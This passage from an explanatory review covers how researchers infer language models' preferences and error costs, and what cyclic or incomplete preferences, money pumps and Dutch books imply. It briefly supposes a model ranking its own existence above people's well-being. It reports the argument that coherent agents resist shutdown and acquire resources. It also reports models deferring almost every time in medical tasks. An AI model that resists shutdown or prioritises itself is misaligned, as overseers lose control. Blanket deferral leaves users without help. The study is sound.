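| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

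The models were poor at describing their own decisions, and all tended to overstate how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. However, comparing these descriptions with the inferred costs favours the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions they were then used to explain. Some models also deferred almost every time in some of the medical tasks. A very low cost of deferring would explain those decisions well, even if the model had not weighed the two kinds of error.

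#### Can a model adopt other costs?

When a prompt specified how to weigh errors, the inferred weights usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target most often, though its weights moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. DeepSeek R1's weights moved the wrong way most often. A hospital that specified how to weigh errors would need to check the model's decisions, not just whether it acknowledged the instruction.

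The inferred costs also changed when Yamin and colleagues added to the decision prompt the probability the model had given in a separate conversation. The model could already produce this estimate from the same evidence, yet it deferred less when the prompt included it, as if deferring had become more costly. Its decisions also became more consistent, matching the newly inferred costs 85–100% of the time.

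This matters for anyone trying to improve a model's decisions by giving it better information. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the true probabilities would help each model if it kept weighing errors the same way. The predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When the researchers instead used error weights inferred from the decisions made with the true probabilities, the correlation rose to 0.75. Some increase was likely because those weights came from the decisions being predicted, but the increase also fits with other evidence that the stated probabilities changed how the models weighed errors.

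### From menus to games and written replies

Even menus designed to measure a specific preference may not predict behaviour in a richer setting. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 15 sets of choices about dividing money or trading it for environmental benefits. The models also played three games with a scripted partner. In one game, each player could contribute up to ten tokens per round to a shared project. Contributing raised the players' combined earnings but lowered the contributor's own.

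They described preferences in both settings with one utility function,

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X and Y are the model's and the partner's earnings, and E is the environmental benefit. The weights m, q and e measure concern for earnings, equality and the environment, and a is the share of concern for earnings that goes to the partner. (The function also divides everything by ten, which doesn't affect the ranking.) A small contribution could mean that a model cares little about its partner, but it could also mean that the model failed to plan ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated short-sightedness, random errors and a tendency to repeat moves along with the preferences.

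Preferences inferred from the 15 sets of menu choices did not consistently predict how the model played the games, but a description fitted to one game predicted play in the others with some success. Most prompts told the model what to value, such as equality or its own earnings, which may have helped its behaviour carry over from one game to another. But the same instructions accompanied the menus, so they can't alone explain why the descriptions fitted to games predicted play better. Those descriptions may have done better because they also included habits such as repeating a move, which a one-off choice can't reveal.

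A model's priorities can also shift when it writes a reply instead of answering a multiple-choice question. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) automatically generated situations in which two values conflict, then compared models' multiple-choice answers with their free-text replies to a simulated user. In the replies, models gave less support to protective values such as harmlessness and more to personal values such as the user's autonomy. One possible reason is that the model is judging a response when it answers a multiple-choice question, but helping someone when it replies to a user.

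A developer who relied on the models' multiple-choice answers would expect more caution than users get. Adding a detailed order of priorities to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, improved the match between the models' replies and the intended ranking by 14%.

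## What do inconsistent choices show about a model's goals?

Inconsistent choices alone show little about a language model's goals, because a model can have goals and still choose inconsistently. It can also choose consistently without having any. A *goal* is an outcome that a system steers towards, changing its methods when circumstances change. A navigation app has a goal in this modest sense, because it finds another route to the same address when a road closes. Choices read off a poster that ranks the town's three projects by merit would be consistent, but the poster doesn't steer towards anything.

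### From consistent choices to goals

Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions describe the choices of larger models well, and concluded that these models have coherent value systems. Inferring utilities from choices relies on *representation theorems*, which prove that choices satisfy certain conditions exactly when some utility function describes them. Examples include Afriat's theorem about budgets and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about gambles. As *Revealed Rationality* points out, "representation" here means a mathematical description of behaviour, not a feature inside a network. Many different utility functions can also fit the same finite set of choices.

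Suppose a model always ranks the art studio first, the bike path second and the climbing wall third. It might be estimating how much each project would help residents, repeating the order in which such projects were praised in its training text, or predicting what a typical town official would say. The same utility function fits the choices perfectly in all three cases.

To tell these cases apart, the official has to change something other than the menu. For example, the official could say that the studio would have to close after a month. A model that is trying to help residents should then stop choosing it, while a model that repeats old praise may not. The official could also check whether the model works towards the studio if given the chance. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment, the prospect of a preferred outcome did not improve the writing.

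Ajayi and colleagues are also sceptical of fitted utility functions, and cite a common view among philosophers that such representations are easy to construct. They think the real test is whether a model's values carry over to new cases. They argue that nobody can trust a model that fails, because its choice in one situation would be no guide to its choice in another. This test is stricter than fitting a fixed list of answers, but passing it doesn't establish that a model has a goal, since a habit of picking the longest description also carries over to new cases.

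The rankings can matter even if no goal produces them. A model that reliably ranks its own existence above people's well-being might give advice that reflects that ranking.

#### Redescribing the options

If a tester describes the options finely enough, a utility function can fit almost any behaviour. Suppose a model picks the studio over the path, the path over the wall and the wall over the studio. No ranking of the three projects fits these answers. But a tester could count "the studio when the path is the alternative" and "the studio when the wall is the alternative" as different options, and do the same for the other projects. There would then be six options, each appearing in only one menu. A utility function that assigns 1 to the three options the model picked and 0 to the other three fits all its answers. The same method works for any other set of answers, so the fit is no evidence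 of a goal, and the utility function can't be used to predict what the model would pick from a new menu.

Some redescriptions are reasonable, though. Sen argued that nobody can judge consistency from choices alone. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses one of his examples, in which a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket but takes an apple when there are two. These choices violate contraction, because the guest picks an apple from the larger menu and rejects the same apple in the smaller one. But the guest has made no mistake, since taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two.

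Bossert and Suzumura handle such cases by listing the options that a norm forbids in each menu. A single preference relation must then explain the choices among the remaining options. For the guest, the norm forbids taking the last apple, and a preference for an apple over nothing explains both choices.

A tester could do the same for a model whose developer has told it never to favour people by nationality. But the tester has to write down the norm before seeing the answers. Otherwise, the tester could excuse any behaviour by choosing a norm that forbids everything except what the model chose.

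### From inconsistent choices to no goals

A cycle among the town's three projects might mean that the model has no goals about them. There are at least seven other explanations, which a tester can investigate in different ways.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Ask each question many more times | The cycle disappears |
| Order effects | Vary positions and labels separately | The choice follows the position or label |
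| Several rankings or personas | Fix the prompt and compare answers given for different reasons | Each group of answers fits its own ranking |
| Goals tied to a context | Ask the same questions inside different tasks | Each task has its own stable ranking |
| Incomplete preferences | Improve one option slightly | The improved option beats the original, but not its rival |
| Options described too coarsely | State the same facts about all three projects in every prompt | The cycle disappears |
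| A few firm goals amid indifference | Compare options that differ in something the model may care about | Choices are consistent on that feature and arbitrary elsewhere |

More than one explanation can be true at once. A model might choose by position because it is indifferent or because it can't rank the options. A tester who finds an order effect should then improve one of the options to help distinguish these causes.

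Chawla and colleagues favour the explanation that a model has several rankings. They point out that developers train models on text by millions of authors with incompatible values, then on feedback from people who may apply different standards to the same comparison. On this view, a cycle is a sign of several sets of values rather than none. It would also mean that an average over many conversations can look stable while individual users get answers based on different values. But their results don't show that each ranking belongs to a separate goal or persona inside the model.

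#### Firm goals amid indifference

Libert and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from inconsistency. They argue that a model can follow human values, whichever values people choose, only if it has a coherent policy. They test for four properties:

- **Stability:** Rewording a situation doesn't change the decision.
- **Monotonicity:** As the stakes rise, the model may switch its decision once, but not back and forth.
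- **Decisiveness:** The model's choices aren't close to a coin toss.
- **Pareto viability:** The model doesn't pick an option when everyone affected prefers another that the relevant authorities permit.

Libert and colleagues tested nine models, and none had a coherent policy across all three simulated jobs. They suggest that the concept of alignment cannot currently be meaningfully applied to agents built on language models.

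That conclusion seems too strong, because the main versions of the jobs were deliberately designed to make both choices morally defensible. A model might waver over whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused customer and still reliably protect people from serious harm. Violations of Pareto viability are harder to excuse, because nobody affected wants the option the model picks.

A model can have a firm goal and still make many inconsistent choices. Suppose a list has 50 outcomes, ten of which involve someone's death, and a model always avoids a death when it can but chooses at random in every other pair. Cycles can form only among three outcomes that all involve a death or all don't, and on average a quarter of those groups form one. The overall cycle rate is therefore about 13%, roughly half the rate for a model that always chooses at random. A tester who reported only the cycle rate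 would miss that the model avoids the death in all 400 pairs that set a death against no death.

### When neither option is better

A model with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs of options unranked. Hare (2010) describes the resulting pattern in *Take the sugar*. Someone has no overall preference between A and B. They prefer A+, a slightly improved A, to A, but still have no overall preference between A+ and B.

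The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes what he calls a *preferential gap* in *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum post about claims that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. Someone may be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. This differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever one gets an extra dollar.

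Suppose a model has a preferential gap between the studio (A) and the path (B), and A+ is the studio with a free kiln. In separate conversations, it might answer as follows:

- {A,B}: A
- {A+,A}: A+
- {A+,B}: B

Only the second answer expresses a preference, though the three together look like a cycle. In the other two menus, the model had to choose and could pick either option without error. It would make a mistake only if it actually preferred A to B, or B to A+.

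The kiln can also distinguish a gap from indifference, whether the model values the two projects equally or doesn't care about town projects at all.

| Model | A or B | A+ or A | A+ or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values both equally | No preference | A+ | A+ |
| Has a preferential gap | No preference | A+ | No preference |
| Doesn't care about the projects | No preference | No preference | No preference |

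When forced to choose, a model with no preference may pick each option about equally often or choose by position. The tester should also try larger improvements. If adding the kiln doesn't settle the choice but adding a kiln, free classes and a second floor does, the model can compare the projects when the difference is large enough. The size of the improvement needed indicates how wide the gap in its preferences is.

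Ajayi and colleagues built ladders in which they improved an option step by step. They cite Hare for the principle that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. The principle holds even if the model's preferences are incomplete, as long as its strict preferences are transitive. But it applies only if the model already preferred A, and at temperature 0, a model that breaks ties in a fixed way can pick A over B every time without preferring it. A fall in the curve is therefore stronger evidence of inconsistency if the model had picked the earlier version in both orders and under several wordings.

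Asking the model whether it can compare the options may not help. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on comparing bundles of items using a given set of preferences. When those preferences didn't determine an answer, the models almost never answered "can't decide", although they got every matched question with a definite answer right. Models that miss gaps in preferences stated in the prompt may well fail to report gaps in their own.

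#### Gap or mixture?

A mixture of rankings can look just like a preferential gap. Suppose a model's rankings all put A+ above A, but half put both versions of the studio above the path and half put both below it. The model will always pick A+ over A, but it will pick each version over the path half the time.

Unlike a model that picks arbitrarily, a model with a mixture has a definite ranking each time it chooses. A tester could look for this ranking by having the model discuss the town's needs, then making two copies of the conversation. One copy offers A or B+, the path with free lighting, and the other offers A+ or B. If the discussion has fixed a ranking and the model picks A over B+, it must also pick A+ over B, because A+ is better than A and B is worse than B+. A model that picks arbitrarily could choose A in one copy and B in the other.

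### How a money pump works

Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend each axiom of expected utility theory. In the simplest pump, someone with cyclic preferences pays for a series of swaps and ends up with the option they started with.

A chooser who can foresee later offers may escape the simplest money pump. Suppose the town has approved the studio, and the model acting for the town prefers the studio to the path, the path to the wall and the wall to the studio. A contractor will offer to swap the studio for the wall, then the wall for the path, then the path for the studio for an extra $100. The model would accept the last swap if it got that far, so accepting the second would lead to the studio minus $100, which the model likes less than the wall. It therefore accepts the first swap, refuses the second and keeps the wall, without losing any money.

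A different set of offers catches even a model that plans ahead:

1. Pay $100 to get the studio now, or wait.
2. After waiting, take the path, or wait again.
3. After waiting twice, take the studio at no extra cost, or the wall.

At the third step, the model would take the wall. Waiting at the second step therefore leads to the wall, so the model would take the path instead. That makes the first step a choice between the studio minus $100 and the path. If the model still prefers the studio after subtracting $100, it pays $100 for something it could have had for free, even though it knew every offer in advance.

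Advance knowledge matters because anyone can lose money to a trader with better information. In arguments of this kind, as the philosopher Rabinowicz describes them, the exploiter knows no more than the victim. We can blame the loss on the victim's preferences or beliefs only when that condition holds.

### Would a model accept the trades?

A cycle found in separate conversations shows how a model answers three unconnected questions. To lose money, the model has to accept a series of offers. If these come in one conversation, the model may refuse to pay a third time because the conversation shows that it has already paid twice. It may also answer "Would you pay $100 to switch?" differently from "Which do you prefer?", just as models that choose one gamble over another often put a higher price on the one they rejected.

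Whether a trader can exploit a cycle also depends on what causes it. Suppose a model's choices come from an equal mixture of three rankings, like those of the adviser who picked the meeting place nearest to where she had taught. The model accepts each swap in the simple pump two thirds of the time. If it uses one ranking throughout a conversation, it never accepts all three swaps, because no ranking favours all three. If each offer comes in a new conversation, it accepts all three with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%, and a trader who repeats each refused offer in another new conversation will eventually complete the circuit.

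So this model is easier to exploit across separate conversations than within one. However, across conversations the trader remembers the earlier swaps and the model doesn't, so Rabinowicz's condition fails, and the loss may be partly due to missing memory. A model with one stable strict ranking would avoid the loss even without memory, because it would refuse at least one of the swaps every time. Either way, the user bears the loss. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* warns that a counterparty could use a model's cycles to extract wealth from the person it acts for.

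Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper investigated such exploitation in 2025. According to *Revealed Rationality*, they observed that intransitive preferences in language models can be directly exploited through money pumps, and incoherent probabilities through *Dutch books*, sets of bets that guarantee a loss whatever happens. The risk is therefore more than theoretical, but finding a profitable series of trades for one set of answers doesn't show how often a model would accept them in a particular setting. A developer could test this by giving a model a budget and offering it the same trades in one conversation and in separate ones.

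Andrews and Sarkar (2026) show the difference between exploitable answers and actual losses in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models, in separate sessions, for the probability that a stock's return would fall within various ranges. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two combined. Someone could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents by betting on the separate ranges and against the combined one, staking a third of a dollar on each bet.

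The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS 120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar use these profits as a measure of incoherence, and nobody actually placed the bets. They stress that incoherent responses may not reflect what a model "truly" believes.

### Do losses push agents towards coherence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, has argued that sufficiently capable agents will act as if they were maximising expected utility, because they should avoid *dominated strategies*. A strategy is dominated if another would have been better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other. The victim in his example, a money pump with slices of pizza, follows such a strategy. His conclusion matters because many writers expect agents that act as if they were maximising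 expected utility to acquire resources and resist shutdown in pursuit of their goals.

Thornley replies that no theorem proves that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem identifies the preferences that expected utility can describe, but it isn't about losses. Dutch book theorems concern losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

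Money pumps could still support the argument without a theorem, so Thornley examines the pump for incomplete preferences. Suppose the model has the studio and can't rank it against the path. It swaps the studio for the path, then swaps the path for a slightly worse studio. Its preferences allow both swaps, but it ends up with a worse studio than it started with.

But its preferences don't require the second swap. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, a model that had given up the original studio would refuse the worse one and keep the path. If the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can plan ahead, the policy protects it from every money pump for completeness without making it act against any preference. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley also concludes that an agent can have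 incomplete preferences and be rational over a sequence of choices, using the example of someone who can't compare a scuba holiday with a safari.

An agent following Thornley's policy starts to look as if its preferences were complete. After swapping the studio for the path, it behaves in later trades as if the path were at least as good as the studio. An observer who sees enough trades may be able to fit a utility function to them, but the function would depend on which offers came first, so it would not be a ranking that the agent had all along.

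The policy requires memory, which is a more practical problem for language models. A model with no record of an earlier conversation can't avoid options worse than one it turned down there. It could avoid the money pump within one conversation and still lose money across several. Giving it a log of past trades would fix this without changing its preferences.

Thornley's case is also weaker when an agent doesn't know what offers are coming. In a later discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, he became less convinced that advance knowledge is reasonable to assume when predicting how advanced AI systems will behave, and he accepted that there may be reason to expect them to have transitive preferences after all. Another commenter challenged him to describe a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that "doesn't seem very dumb", and he replied that he was working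 on it. The post therefore shows that coherence isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that capable systems will lack it.

An agent that loses money through inconsistent choices still needs a reason to change its preferences. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the core requirements of standard decision theory can be justified only to agents who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. A language model may have no such desire, but its developers and users often want its dispositions to be stable, so the pressure to choose consistently may come mainly from them.

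Training a model to make accurate forecasts can make its beliefs more coherent, even if no one is aiming for coherence. *Revealed Rationality* cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who trained models on the outcomes of forecasts and found fewer contradictions between the models' probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar also found that models with more coherent forecasts tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91). This makes sense because the true probabilities are coherent, so a model that gets close to them can't contradict itself much.

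Questions of value have no agreed answers to play the same role. Training could still make a model's preferences more coherent if developers penalise contradictions or consistently reward the same trade-offs. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in larger models, but Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with size within the GPT-5.4 family. Capability alone may therefore not make a model's values coherent.
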